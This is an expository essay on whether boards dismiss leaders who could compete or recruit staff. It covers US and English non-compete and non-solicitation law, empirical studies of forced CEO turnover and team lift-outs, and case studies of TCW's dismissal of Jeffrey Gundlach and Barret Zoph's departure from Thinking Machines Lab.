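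Reeves recovered only $20,009 for the loss of his staff, which was the extra cost of recruiting replacements. He got $22,000 for the client list, or $10 a name. His firm had typically lost one or two clients a month, but it lost 144 to the new practice in a year, and the trial judge put the lost future business at only $36,000. A company that loses 20 of its best engineers to a dismissed leader cannot rely on a court to make good the loss.

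The money won't come quickly either. The Reeves case took five years to reach a final decision. Bancroft-Whitney waited more than four years to win and then needed another trial to settle the damages. A threat to sue may still be useful beforehand, particularly against the leader's new employer, which has more money to lose and may want to keep her well away from anything like Glen's index cards.

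### Whether a leader can promise not to recruit

A board might accept that its former leader will compete and ask only that she not recruit its staff. It is unclear whether California courts would enforce such a non-solicitation agreement.

The older authority is *Loral Corp. v. Moyes* (1985), which Stimmel Law describes. Robert Moyes, an executive and director of Loral, promised on leaving not to raid its employees. He almost immediately became president of a division at another company and offered jobs to several key Loral people, and Loral spent more than $400,000 on recruiting. The trial court sided with Moyes, but the Court of Appeal held that his promise was valid. Loral's employees could still apply for jobs at his new company, as long as he didn't approach them first.

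Edwards's contract with Arthur Andersen contained a similar promise, but he did not challenge it, so the California Supreme Court did not rule on it. In *AMN Healthcare v. Aya Healthcare Services* (2018), the Court of Appeal struck down a promise not to solicit a staffing agency's employees because the people who had made it were recruiters, and it kept them from doing their ordinary work. The judges also doubted that the reasoning in *Loral* was still valid after *Edwards*. A federal court in California followed them in *Barker v. Insight Global* (2019), and WSGR lists courts outside the state that have done the same.

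The newer cases are probably the better guide to what a court would do now. A company could still argue that its departing chief executive, who negotiated her promise with a lawyer's help, is more like Moyes than a recruiter who signed a standard form. Doing so would be riskier now than in 2023. Haynes Boone's *California Doubles Down on Its Non-Compete Prohibition* noted that the new laws do not define a non-compete agreement. If a court found the promise void under the same chapter of the code, the company might have committed a civil violation just by asking for it.

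### Dismissed on Friday, calling colleagues on Saturday

Suppose a California company dismisses its chief executive on a Friday. She has no seat on the board and has signed nothing about recruiting. On Saturday she accepts a job with a competitor and calls ten former colleagues, all employed at will.

She can tell them where she is going, ask them to come too and offer them more money. She can also call the people she thinks are best. She should not have the company's salary list in front of her, because the court in Bancroft-Whitney regarded unpublished salaries as confidential. It is less clear what happens if she simply remembers what the head of research earns. She could avoid the difficulty by asking him, since employees may disclose their own pay. (Glen advised Bender's recruiter against asking, on the grounds that people would exaggerate.)

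Her freedom on Saturday does not excuse what she did earlier in the week. If she gave the competitor a list of engineers on Wednesday, she breached her duty, and the company can still sue her. If she deleted files on her way out, ordinary job offers may look like part of a campaign against the company, as they did in Reeves. If one of the ten has a fixed-term contract, persuading him to break it can make her liable even without any other wrongful act.

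One of her calls is to the chief technology officer, who can listen to her offer, negotiate his own terms, accept the job and resign on Monday. But he remains an officer until he resigns. If he spends Sunday calling his engineers on her behalf, or sends her a chart of who works on what, he is doing what Glen did. She may be liable for cooperating in his breach, as Bender was for cooperating in Glen's. She would be much safer calling the engineers herself.

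An ordinary engineer has more freedom but still owes the employer some loyalty. According to the Restatement, colleagues may normally agree, while still employed, to compete together after their contracts end. A court may take a different view if several key people agree to leave at once and give the employer no chance to train replacements. A contract can also forbid staff to compete or solicit while they are employed. WSGR cites a 2020 decision holding that section 16600 does not apply to such terms.

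The same calls would probably have breached her duties on Thursday, when she was still chief executive, but her dismissal freed her to make them. A board that dismisses a leader because it suspects her of recruiting for a competitor may therefore enable her to recruit openly, although it can still pursue a claim over what she did before.

A leader who loses her job but keeps a board seat is in a more awkward position, because directors owe fiduciary duties too. In the discharged officer's case, the two men technically remained directors for several months because the company had not elected replacements. The judges in Bancroft-Whitney nevertheless distinguished that case from Glen's. A cautious leader would resign her seat before trying to recruit former colleagues.

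### Other American states

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, issued a rule that would have banned most non-compete agreements nationwide but left existing agreements with senior executives in force. A federal court in Texas blocked the rule that August. The FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025, according to Foley & Lardner's *Noncompete Agreements in 2026* (2026). Boyle (2026) reported in *Restrictive covenants* that the FTC removed the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations in early 2026.

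The commission now pursues individual employers. In June 2026 it finalized a settlement with Rollins, a pest-control company that had imposed two-year non-competes on more than 18,000 employees, many of them poorly paid. Herrick's *Significant 2026 Developments in Employee Mobility and Restrictive Covenant Law* (2026) describes a broader trend towards protecting lower-paid workers. That trend does little for chief executives. A bill that passed the New York Senate in June 2026, but never came to a vote in the Assembly, would have exempted anyone earning at least $500,000 from its protections. Wyoming's 2025 ban on non-competes exempts executives and managers.

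Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma have broader bans on noncompete agreements. Washington Governor Bob Ferguson signed one on March 23, 2026. From June 30, 2027, it will void nearly all noncompete agreements, including existing ones. It also covers clauses that make people forfeit or repay money if they compete. Until then, Washington enforces noncompete agreements for up to 18 months against employees who earn enough.

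Washington's statute allows non-solicitation agreements within limits, unlike the recent California decisions. A company there may therefore not be able to stop its former leader from founding a competitor, but may be able to stop her from recruiting its staff. Such an agreement might leave most of the competitive harm in place but make the break-even share of the staff less likely to follow her.

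Florida has moved in the opposite direction with its CHOICE Act, which has been in force since July 1, 2025, and applies to people who earn more than twice the average wage in the relevant county. Faegre Drinker's *Top 10 Noncompete Developments of 2025* (2026) sets out the conditions for a noncompete under the act. The employee must have seven days to consider the agreement and must acknowledge in writing that the job will involve confidential information or customer relationships. The agreement can last up to four years, less any garden leave. It can cover only jobs similar to the old one, or jobs in which the employee would probably use the former employer's confidential information or customer relationships.

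If those conditions are met, a Florida court must order the former employee to stop competing while the case is pending, unless clear and convincing evidence shows that the agreement is unenforceable. This would greatly help a board considering a dismissal, because a competitor is unlikely to wait four years for a chief executive, and the board can expect an order early enough to prevent much of the harm.

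In some states, whether an employer can enforce a non-compete clause depends on how the employment ended. Under agreements signed in Virginia since July 1, 2026, an employer cannot enforce the clause against someone it dismisses without cause unless it pays severance or other compensation that it disclosed at signing. A board that dismissed its chief executive only because it had lost confidence in her would have to pay her to keep her from joining a competitor. The payment requirement would not apply if she resigned.

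These differences can lead both sides to race to court. Suppose a chief executive works in Florida under a four-year agreement and, after her dismissal, moves to a company in San Francisco. Florida's statute covers people whose main workplace is in the state, whatever law their contract names, but California's section 16600.5 makes the same agreement unenforceable wherever she signed it. Her former employer would want a Florida judge to hear the case first, and she would want a judge in California. Directors who rely on the contract may therefore have to litigate in two states just when they most need to reassure staff.

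### English law

English courts enforce non-compete clauses only if they are reasonable, a test that dates back to a 1711 case. An employer has to show that the clause protects a legitimate interest, such as confidential information or client relationships, and goes no further than necessary. A court may well uphold a short ban on joining direct competitors for a chief executive who knows the company's plans. In 2025 the UK government published options for reform that ranged from limiting the length of these clauses to banning them.

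Whether the promise binds her can also depend on how she is dismissed. In *General Billposting v. Atkinson* (1909), the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a company that had wrongfully dismissed its manager could not enforce his promise not to compete. Wrongful dismissal includes dismissing someone without the notice the contract requires. Later judges have questioned the rule, but directors who remove a chief executive overnight may still release her from her non-compete agreement, unless the contract lets them pay her in place of notice.

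## Whether boards dismiss less when leaders are free to compete

If fear of competition stops boards from dismissing their leaders, dismissals should become more common when the law makes it harder for a former leader to join a competitor. A single company's records would rarely show this, but economists can count forced turnover, in which a board dismisses or pushes out its chief executive, across thousands of companies and see whether it rises after such a legal change.

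Financial economists working over 30 to 40 years had found only a weak link between a company's performance and the firing of its chief executive, according to an interview in ISBInsight, the research magazine of the Indian School of Business. Directors may be too friendly with the people they supervise, or unable to tell bad management from bad luck. But they may also be right to hesitate, if a mediocre chief executive would do the company more damage at a competitor than in her present job.

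Ignoring staff departures, the invented firm is worth 70 under its leader and 100 under a successor. If the leader would cost the firm 40 by joining a competitor, dismissing her leaves it worth 60, so the board keeps her. If an enforceable non-compete agreement cuts that loss to 10, dismissing her leaves the firm worth 90, so the board dismisses her. A better leader, under whom the firm is worth 95, keeps her job in both cases. Stricter enforcement should therefore lead to more dismissals, mostly of poor performers.

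### Who signs a non-compete agreement

The simplest test would compare chief executives who have signed non-compete agreements with those who haven't. *An Empirical Analysis of Noncompetition Clauses and Other Restrictive Postemployment Covenants* (Bishara, Martin and Thomas, 2015) examined 874 chief executives' contracts. About 84 percent of those from companies based outside California contained a non-compete clause, according to *Covenants Not To Compete*, a post on a California corporate law blog.

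Kini, Williams and Yin's *CEO Noncompete Agreements, Job Risk, and Compensation* (2021) uses a larger collection of contracts, filed by some 1,500 large listed American companies between 1992 and 2014. Roughly half the chief executives had no employment contract on file. The slides in the FTC's *Non-compete Clauses in the Workplace* (2020) count each year a chief executive spent under a contract as one observation, and 60.3 percent of these 17,486 observations had a non-compete clause.

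Some noncompete clauses are narrow. PetSmart's chief executive agreed to stay out of the pet superstore business for a year after leaving for any reason, including dismissal. The contract defined a superstore partly by its floor space, and Williams pointed out in the FTC's workshop transcript *Non-Competes in the Workplace* (2020) that in practice this meant Petco.

Comparing chief executives with and without noncompete clauses would be misleading because companies and executives choose whether to have them. Kini and colleagues found that the clauses were more common when a company expected more harm if its chief executive left for a competitor, and less common when the chief executive had more to lose from being unable to move.

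Suppose chief executives in a volatile industry refuse to sign noncompete clauses because they expect to need another job soon. Boards in that industry also dismiss people often, so a researcher would find many dismissals among executives without clauses and might wrongly conclude that signing one protects a chief executive. The opposite error is possible if strict boards both insist on clauses and dismiss quickly, because the researcher might then attribute the dismissals to the clauses.

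Feng, De Cesari and Stathopoulos note in *Outside Employment Opportunities and Tournament Incentives* that companies underreport noncompete clauses. Some chief executives who appear free to compete have therefore probably signed one.

Other chief executives have signed clauses that a court would throw out. Bishara and colleagues found non-compete clauses in 62.4 percent of the 162 contracts from companies headquartered in California, where such clauses have long been void. In Kini and colleagues' sample, about 40 percent of Californian chief executives with contracts had one. DirecTV, based in California, signed a contract with its chief executive in 2010 that specified New York law. In it, he promised to stay out of the multichannel video business in the United States and Latin America for two years after leaving.

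Williams doubted that executives at this level agree to such terms out of ignorance. He suggested that those who receive severance can set the cost of honoring the promise against that severance for tax purposes, although he had no data on how often this happens. A company may also choose the law of the state where its main competitor is based, hoping to sue there. The clause may therefore keep some chief executives from joining competitors as long as no one challenges it in a California court.

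### What happens when a state changes its law

A better test uses legal changes that neither the board nor the chief executive chose. Feng and colleagues count nine American states that made non-compete agreements easier to enforce between 1993 and 2018, and six that made them harder. Florida made them easier to enforce in 1996 and Ohio did so in 2004. Texas made them harder to enforce in 1994, then easier in 2010.

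To measure changes in noncompete law, researchers usually ask twelve questions about each state's law, such as who carries the burden of proof and whether a judge may repair a badly written clause. Williams described a case in which a judge did repair one. An Illinois contract barred an employee from competing "for 12" without giving a unit of time. The employee joined another company two weeks later and claimed to have understood the term as 12 days, but the judge added the word "months".

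The researchers then compare dismissals before and after a state changes its rules. Suppose boards in a state that tightens its rules dismiss 20 of every 1,000 chief executives in the year before and 35 in the year after. A recession might explain part of the increase, so the researchers also look at states whose rules stayed the same. If dismissals there rose from 20 to 28, they attribute only 7 of the 15 additional dismissals to the new rules.

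This calculation assumes that the two groups of states would have followed the same trend without the legal changes. A local slump could make that assumption false in any one state, but similar slumps are less likely to have followed the changes by coincidence in Florida in 1996, Ohio in 2004 and Colorado in 2011.

The most direct study of this question is *Enforceability of Noncompetition Agreements and Forced Turnovers of Chief Executive Officers* (Lin, Peters and Seo, 2022). It found that when a state made non-compete agreements more enforceable, boards became more likely to force out their CEOs, and these dismissals depended more on the company's performance.

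The effects were stronger at companies facing more serious threats from competitors and in industries where competitors were more likely to poach staff. This is good evidence that competitive harm explains the effects. If a general change in attitudes had made directors bolder, there would be little reason for the effects to be strongest where a departing leader could do the most damage.

Investors also reacted more favorably to news of a chief executive's departure when enforceability had increased. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that boards were making better decisions about whom to replace. They may be right, but investors would react more favorably even if boards chose exactly as before, because each departure would be less likely to strengthen a competitor.

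Some of the extra forced departures might have happened anyway as resignations. A struggling chief executive with an offer from a competitor can resign before the board acts, and her departure then counts as voluntary. If a non-compete agreement stops her from taking the offer, she may stay until the board pushes her out. Forced turnover would then rise because losing the outside option changed her decision, even if the directors were no more willing to dismiss her.

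But stricter enforcement also makes it harder to find a successor. The best candidate may work for a competitor and have a non-compete agreement of her own, and Feng and colleagues point out that companies may struggle to recruit from outside when executives cannot move freely. Lin and colleagues measured the combined effect of reducing the harm a dismissed leader can do by competing and narrowing the choice of successors. The fear of competition alone may therefore hold boards back more than their results imply.

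### The same company with and without a clause

Because Kini and colleagues had read the contracts, they could compare years when a company's chief executive had a non-compete clause with years when the same company's chief executive had none. They combined this with the changes in state law. Since the comparison is within one company, it isn't distorted by a board that is always strict or always lenient, but it can be by one that becomes stricter when it introduces a clause. Williams acknowledged that the method was imperfect.

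Turnover followed performance more closely when the chief executive had a non-compete clause. Williams said that a chief executive without one gets "more leash", because even someone who isn't very good may be able to take the company's secrets to a competitor.

He added that the effect tended to appear in states where a non-compete remains enforceable after the company fires the person who signed it. This makes the explanation more convincing, because a clause that lapses on dismissal might discourage a chief executive from resigning but would not protect the company from competitive harm if the directors dismissed her.

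Companies may pay for this protection. Kini and colleagues found that chief executives with more enforceable agreements received higher total pay and more incentive pay. They argue that chief executives want compensation for the greater risk of losing their jobs with few other options. The company pays much of it in shares because a chief executive worried about dismissal might otherwise avoid risks, for example by cutting research spending.

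Other studies of pay point in the opposite direction. Garmaise (2011) found that executives earned less where non-compete agreements were more enforceable. Kim (2022), in *CEO Bargaining Power and Compensation*, studied the inevitable disclosure doctrine, under which a court can bar someone from a competing job because she could hardly avoid using her old employer's secrets there. When state courts that had adopted the doctrine rejected it, chief executives' pay rose, and it rose most at companies whose chief executives had gained the most freedom to move.

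Bargaining theory predicts Kim's result, since a better outside option should never lower a leader's pay. The findings may be compatible if timing matters. A chief executive negotiating a new contract can demand higher pay for signing a non-compete agreement, while one who signed years ago can only lose leverage when her state tightens the law.

Feng and colleagues offer a different explanation for chief executives' higher pay. When enforcement tightened, the gap between the chief executive's pay and the average pay of the other top executives grew by about $840,000. They argue that companies were making the top job more attractive to deputies who now had fewer chances elsewhere. If so, the chief executive's higher pay may have little to do with her risk of dismissal. The evidence on pay is much less settled than the evidence on dismissals.

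### Why a restrained leader may resist harder

A non-compete agreement also makes losing the job worse for the leader. Golubov and Zhong (2025), in *Non-Compete Agreements and the Market for Corporate Control*, looked for signs of this in takeovers of listed American companies between 1981 and 2013. A buyer from the same industry can often run the combined business with its own managers, so the target's chief executive is likely to lose her job.

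Golubov and Zhong scored each state's law from 0 to 12. When a state's score rose by one point, a company there became 5.2 percent less likely to be the target of a takeover by a company in its own industry. The bids that did arrive met more resistance:

- The chance that the target's managers treated a bid as hostile or unsolicited rose by 4.69 percentage points, or about 74 percent. That implies an increase from roughly 6 percent of bids to 11 percent.
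- The premium over the target's market price rose by 4.73 percentage points, about an eighth more than the earlier average.
- The share of bids that buyers withdrew rose by 5.9 percentage points, compared with an average of 13.1 percent.

Takeovers also became less frequent and less likely to succeed. This is evidence against the explanation that premiums rose because buyers would pay more for a company whose staff cannot easily leave, which should have made takeovers more frequent and more likely to succeed.

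Two further checks suggest that chief executives' concern for their own jobs explains the fall in same-industry takeovers. Golubov and Zhong found no reliable effect on takeovers by companies from other industries, where buyers are more likely to keep the existing managers. The fall in same-industry takeovers was also smaller at companies whose chief executives were close to retirement and so had less need of another job.

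Resisting a takeover is easier than resisting a dismissal. The chief executive usually deals with the buyer and can discourage a bid before it becomes serious, but she can't veto a vote to remove her. So these results can't show how hard she would fight her own board, though they do suggest she has more reason to fight. Lawyers' fees or months of infighting could do the company a lot of harm without changing the number of dismissals.

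How much a leader stands to lose from dismissal depends on what she can do next. Golubov and Zhong cite Garmaise's finding that non-compete agreements lead executives to move within their industry less often and to get smaller raises when they change companies. They also cite Ertimur, Rawson, Rogers and Zechman (2018), who found that the agreements tend to leave specialist chief executives out of work for a time more often than generalists.

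PetSmart's chief executive could presumably have run a clothing chain right after leaving. A chief executive who has spent her career in one technical field has a much weaker outside option if she must stay out of that field for two years. She would probably also do the most harm at a competitor. The board therefore gains most from non-compete agreements with the leaders who have the strongest reason to fight dismissal.

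In listed companies, the protection boards gain from tighter enforcement seems to outweigh the extra resistance from leaders. Lin and colleagues found that forced turnover rose after enforcement tightened. Resistance could still have canceled out the benefit if most of the increase came from leaders who would previously have resigned.

### Young companies that depend on their staff

These results come mainly from large listed companies with established products and shareholders who can sell. Few of these companies resemble a young research firm whose main asset is its staff. Golubov and Zhong looked separately at takeovers of privately held targets, including small and high-tech ones, and found that stricter enforcement had no significant effect on the number of takeovers. They suggest that non-compete agreements may be less common below the top ranks. Their findings on private targets do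 not show whether enforcement affects dismissals.

California appears in neither of Feng and colleagues' lists of states that changed their rules, so a study built on those changes can use Californian companies only for comparison. Researchers then have to use what happened in states such as Ohio or Georgia to infer how boards behave where leaders have always been free to compete.

Much of the evidence also comes from states that tightened restrictions on leaders, and loosening those restrictions may not have an equal and opposite effect. In Feng and colleagues' study of pay gaps, the results for states that loosened their rules were weak, and companies in those states were already following a different trend before the law changed.

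A study of financial advisers by Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2019) gives more direct evidence on the effect of loosening restrictions. The economist Kurt Lavetti told the FTC workshop that an industry change had made it easier for advisers to leave with their clients. Firms then became less willing to fire advisers, and misconduct increased. Advisers don't run companies, but their hold over clients is rather like a research leader's hold over colleagues, since the firm owns neither relationship.

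None of these studies directly measures how much boards fear losing the staff who would follow a leader. That fear may still have influenced Lin and colleagues' results, because a state that tightens its law restricts ordinary employees as well as chief executives. Lavetti and two co-authors estimated that going from the law of one of the most lenient states to that of one of the strictest reduces workers' job mobility by about 9 percent. After such a change, a board has less reason to worry about a lift-out, which could help explain why the effect on dismissals was stronger in industries prone to poaching. Kini and colleagues come closer to isolating the leader's own freedom to compete, because they compare chief executives with and without a clause at the same company.

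The finding that boards dismiss leaders less often when they are free to compete probably applies to a young research firm. The effect may well be larger there, because a leader who knows the firm's unfinished work could do it great harm at a competitor. But a non-compete agreement with the leader alone would solve only part of the board's problem, because her colleagues could still resign.

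## How a team follows its leader to a new employer

An employer that hires a competitor's whole team gets people who are already used to working together. In *A Home Fit For Heroes?*, Maister (2007) drew on his consulting work in several professions to describe a huge desire among firms to grow by attracting whole departments from their competitors.

### From the first approach to a working team

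A lift-out begins with a leader who might bring people and a backer who might pay for them. Her colleagues haven't agreed to anything yet, and she has good reason to exaggerate how many will come. The backer can check only by talking to them, and each conversation makes it more likely that her employer will hear of the plan. Some lift-outs presumably end at this point, with the employer either giving the leader a raise or dismissing her. A leader who has already lost her job has less to hide, but she needs the backer's money quickly because her colleagues may settle in under her successor.

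She and the backer then choose whom to invite. The most prominent colleagues are the obvious choice, but their work may depend on people unknown outside the firm. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) gives the account of an analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank and spent three days trying to get information from a company, when an assistant at Merrill would have obtained it in less than an hour.

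Employers seem to pay more for colleagues who move together. Marx and Timmermans (2017), in *Hiring Molecules, Not Atoms*, studied nongovernmental workers in Denmark and found that people who changed jobs together earned 5.5 percent more than those who moved independently. The premium was higher for people whose skills were related but not identical, and it wasn't confined to highly skilled workers.

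The offer is difficult to design because each person's value to the backer depends on who else accepts. Suppose a team of ten would earn a backer $10 million a year, but half the team would earn only $2 million. If each person is paid $600,000, the backer makes $4 million on the whole team and loses $1 million on half of it, so the backer wants to hire anyone only if most of them come. But in the coordination model, employees are much more willing to leave if they're guaranteed a job regardless of how many others follow. If the backer insists on a minimum number, everyone may wait for someone else to resign, but a backer who guarantees every job may end up paying for half a team. Anyone the others regard as indispensable can also hold out for more.

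Once people have accepted, they have to leave at roughly the same time. If they resign over several weeks, the employer can try to keep those who remain with raises, promotions and appeals to loyalty. Even when people resign together, some may change their minds, as three of those who resigned with Judson Glen from the publisher Bancroft-Whitney soon did. The team also needs its software and client records. Rebuilding them takes months, and copying them gives the old employer a trade-secrets claim that it might otherwise lack.

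The new employer then has to make the group productive. Two banks that hired groups from the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert failed to do this. When Drexel collapsed in February 1990, Arthur Kirsch, the head of its equity operation, took 70 professionals to County NatWest, the American securities arm of a British bank. Groysberg and colleagues report that most of the stars left within two years because they could not rebuild their business there. Kirsch resigned in December 1992, and the bank gave up its ambitions. Barclays' investment bank also hired 40 star analysts and salespeople from Drexel in 1990. It soon asked the head of its equities division to step down because of losses, and his successor asked many of the recruits to leave.

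Groysberg and colleagues argue that existing staff often resent a star's pay, withhold information and stop cooperating. A group that arrives together can at least rely on its own members, but the Drexel teams show that this may not be enough. These teams were unusual, though, because their bank had just failed and they had little choice about leaving.

### How performance changes when a star moves

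Groysberg and colleagues studied 1,052 star analysts at 78 American investment banks between 1988 and 1996. They tracked how the analysts' rankings changed when the analysts switched banks, and interviewed 86 analysts and their supervisors at 24 of the banks.

These analysts research companies for investors. Groysberg and colleagues chose them because little else about the job changes when they switch employers. Most stay in the New York area, follow the same industry and serve the same investors. Analysts should therefore be among the workers most able to take their performance with them, and 85 percent of the people interviewed on Wall Street believed that analysts' performance didn't depend on the bank. Stars were analysts in the annual rankings of the magazine *Institutional Investor*, which asks money managers to score analysts on criteria such as earnings estimates, stock selection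 and service. Fewer than 5 percent of analysts made the list in 1996.

After a move, stars' performance fell by about 20 percent on average, and it had not recovered five years later. The size of the fall depended on where they went:

- A quarter of the moves were from one of the six biggest banks to a smaller one, and these analysts' performance fell the most.
- In 57 percent of the moves the two banks had similar capabilities, and performance dipped for only two years.
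- The other 18 percent were moves up to one of the biggest banks. These analysts often avoided a dip, although they did no better than before.

*Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) also compared analysts who moved alone with those who moved with teammates. The decline in performance was especially pronounced among those who moved alone, while those who moved with teammates showed no significant decline, either at first or over the longer term.

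Suppose a head of research produces 100 at her old firm and 80 after moving alone to a similar one. The loss of 20 evidently comes from something she left behind. If she produces 100 when four colleagues move with her, working with them may account for most of that 20. But if she also produces 100 after moving alone to a firm with better resources, those resources can make up for the missing colleagues, so there is no single correct way to divide the 20 between her team and her old firm.

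The remaining 80 does not belong to her alone either, because her new employer also has assistants, a sales force and a name that clients trust. An older study of 2,086 mutual fund managers, which Groysberg and colleagues cite, attributed 30 percent of a fund's performance to the manager and 70 percent to the institution.

Analysts were not randomly assigned to move alone or with colleagues, which weakens the comparison between the two groups. Leaders whose colleagues will follow them may be better managers to begin with, and employers may plan more carefully for a whole team. Analysts may also move near their peak, in which case some of the decline would have happened anyway. These analysts mostly chose when to leave, whereas a dismissed leader may have to take a worse job at a worse time, so her performance could fall further.

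Still, the results support the earlier assumption that a leader does more harm at a competitor when more of her staff follow her. They also suggest that the greatest threat to a board is a rival with better resources than its own company, since the leader may lose little by moving there even without her team.

Investors seem to have thought that banks could spare a single star analyst. In an earlier version of the paper, Groysberg and Nanda (2004) found that investors treated a star's departure as neither good nor bad for the bank left behind. The bank that hired the star lost 0.74 percent of its market value on average when it announced the hire. About 65 percent of the stars left their new employers within five years. Unlike a large bank, which has many analysts, a young research firm may have only one person who can do what its leader does.

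Some stars start their own firms instead. In *Does Individual Performance Affect Entrepreneurial Mobility?*, Groysberg, Nanda and Prats (2007) found that star analysts were more likely than other analysts to become entrepreneurs, and that their ventures were more likely to survive. A leader with an outstanding record can therefore make a more believable threat to found a competitor.

### TCW and Jeffrey Gundlach

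In 2009 TCW, a Los Angeles investment firm owned by the French bank Société Générale, managed about $110 billion. Jeffrey Gundlach, its chief investment officer and best-known bond manager, oversaw more than 60 percent of it. The Los Angeles Times' *TCW under pressure to perform after split* reported that the firm's star managers ran their teams almost as separate businesses and shared the fees with TCW. TCW said Gundlach earned $135 million between 2005 and 2009.

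That June the chief executive quit, and Société Générale brought back a former president, Marc Stern, to run the firm. Gundlach was outraged and said TCW had broken a promise to hand control to younger managers. TCW said he then threatened to leave and take his team. Gundlach later testified that he had never wanted to leave and had only made contingency plans, because he believed the firm meant to get rid of him to save money.

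A threat like this can cause a dismissal as well as prevent one, because keeping the leader is no longer safe either. The invented firm described earlier is worth 70 under its leader and, if half the staff would follow her to a competitor, 50 after her dismissal. Suppose the directors now see a 60 percent chance that she will leave anyway, at a time that suits her, and that the firm would then be worth only 30. The firm is worth 46 on average if they keep her, so they do better to dismiss her first.

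TCW found replacements before it dismissed Gundlach. On Friday, December 4, 2009, TCW (2009) announced that it would buy Metropolitan West (MetWest), a bond manager with about $30 billion in assets and more than 115 employees. MetWest's managers would take over Gundlach's accounts immediately. In the same press release, TCW said it had relieved him of his duties and removed him from its board. The purchase cost about $300 million, according to court documents cited by Financial Advisor, a trade magazine.

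Gundlach founded a rival, DoubleLine, within two weeks. Oaktree Capital, which five former TCW executives had started in 1995, backed him. More than 40 of his staff joined him within weeks, and the Los Angeles Times' *More brain drain from TCW* (2009) put the loss that December at nearly two-thirds of his team. That exceeds both break-even departure shares calculated earlier for the invented firm, 17 and 50 percent. TCW could bear the loss because it had just acquired people who made losing the old team much less costly.

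Clients also withdrew about $25 billion by the end of January, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Star fund manager's ouster has cost TCW about $25 billion*. Even if all of it came from accounts that Gundlach had overseen, TCW kept more than three-fifths of the money in those accounts.

Most of the money that clients withdrew from TCW did not go to Gundlach's new firm, DoubleLine. DoubleLine was managing only about $3 billion at the time, so competition from it can explain at most about an eighth of the early withdrawals. TCW would probably still have lost many of those clients if Gundlach had quit fund management.

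The competitive harm grew later, partly because DoubleLine could not offer mutual funds until April 2010. By September 2011 it managed more than $16 billion, and most of its growth had come from individual investors. Ablan and Pressman reported for Reuters that pension funds and other institutions had largely stayed away because of TCW's lawsuit. The suit had some of the effect of a non-compete agreement, although no court had ordered Gundlach to stop competing.

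TCW had sued in January 2010, and Trust Company of the West (2010), a TCW company, repeated the allegations in a further suit that December. It claimed that by September 2009, while they still worked there, Gundlach and three colleagues had begun copying its software, trading records and contact details for 24,000 clients and prospects. It also accused them of recruiting nearly the whole bond group in order to cripple the firm. Gundlach conceded that some of his team had brought data to DoubleLine, but said that they had deleted or returned it and had never used it.

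In September 2011 a jury found that Gundlach had breached his fiduciary duty and misappropriated trade secrets. It awarded TCW nothing for the breach and ordered the firm to pay him and the three colleagues $66.7 million in unpaid wages, though he had wanted nearly $500 million. One juror told the Los Angeles Times (*TCW-Gundlach trial ends in split verdicts*) that TCW seemed to have been planning to fire him, and that it was hard to put a figure on harm that was partly self-inflicted. So the preparations that let TCW survive the dismissal may have weakened its claim for damages.

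TCW wanted $89 million for the trade secrets. The two sides settled on undisclosed terms before the judge decided what TCW should receive, the Los Angeles Times reported in *TCW and Jeffrey Gundlach reach settlement* (December 2011).

By August 2012 TCW managed $128 billion including MetWest's assets, and DoubleLine managed $35 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *TCW fund assets double to $40B since Gundlach's departure* (2012). TCW's total was higher than when it dismissed Gundlach, but lower than the roughly $140 billion that TCW and MetWest had managed between them at that time. TCW had also promised employees shares that would eventually amount to 20 percent of its equity, partly to bring in MetWest's principals and partly to keep its other managers from leaving.

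Even so, TCW kept most of its clients and remained a large firm. Eric Jacobson, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, thought the firm "could have imploded" without MetWest.

### Why Saatchi's old agency fared worse

The investors in the advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi kept the company and the accounts that did not follow Maurice Saatchi, but the agency fared much worse than TCW.

The difference from TCW may come from what the clients were buying. TCW could hand an existing bond portfolio to new managers on the day it dismissed Gundlach, and a client who did nothing stayed with the firm. An advertising client pays largely for campaigns that nobody has made yet, so it has less reason to stay with an agency after the people it trusts to create them have left. A research laboratory is probably more like the advertising agency, since much of its value depends on work its staff haven't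 done yet.

### Thinking Machines Lab and Barret Zoph

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, runs Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of about $12 billion. By January 2026 it had released one product, Tinker, which helps developers adapt existing AI models, and had been in talks to raise money at a valuation of around $50 billion.

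On Wednesday, January 14, 2026, Murati announced that the company had parted ways with Barret Zoph, a co-founder and its chief technology officer. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati's AI Startup* (2026) reported that she named Soumith Chintala to succeed him. An hour later, according to The Information, Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, announced that OpenAI had hired Zoph. OpenAI had also hired Luke Metz, another co-founder, and Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team. All three had worked at OpenAI before.

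The companies gave different accounts of Zoph's departure. Murati told her staff that Thinking Machines had fired him for "unethical conduct", according to a person who spoke to The Information. Simo told OpenAI's staff in a memo that Zoph had told Murati on Monday he was considering leaving, that Murati had fired him on Wednesday, and that OpenAI did not share her concerns about him. Simo said publicly that the hiring had been in the works for several weeks. Zoph and the two companies did not respond on the record to Kahn and Goldman (2026) for *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*.

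The two accounts can both be true, since a company can dismiss for misconduct someone who was already thinking of leaving. But the timing affects how much of the loss to blame on the dismissal. If OpenAI had been negotiating with all three for weeks, Thinking Machines might have lost them anyway, and dismissing Zoph mainly removed its chance to change his mind. The one-hour gap fits Simo's claim that the talks had started well before that Wednesday.

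On Thursday, two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were reported to be leaving, with Guy also going to OpenAI. Another co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had left for Meta late in 2025, so the lab had lost three co-founders within months. It kept Murati, its product and a new chief technology officer who could start at once. Several of its investors told The Information that the announcement had come as a complete surprise, which can't have helped the talks about new funding. The lab had so little to sell that its loss can't be measured as TCW's could, by the assets that clients withdrew.

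It isn't clear that Metz and Schoenholz moved out of loyalty to Zoph. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money, and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". Kahn and Goldman add that young labs may struggle to get enough computing power, and that staff may prefer shares in an established company because they expect to be able to sell them sooner. OpenAI kept the group together by having Metz and Schoenholz report to Zoph. The analyst studies suggest that their work should have suffered little, because they were joining a larger company, with colleagues and in a place they already knew.

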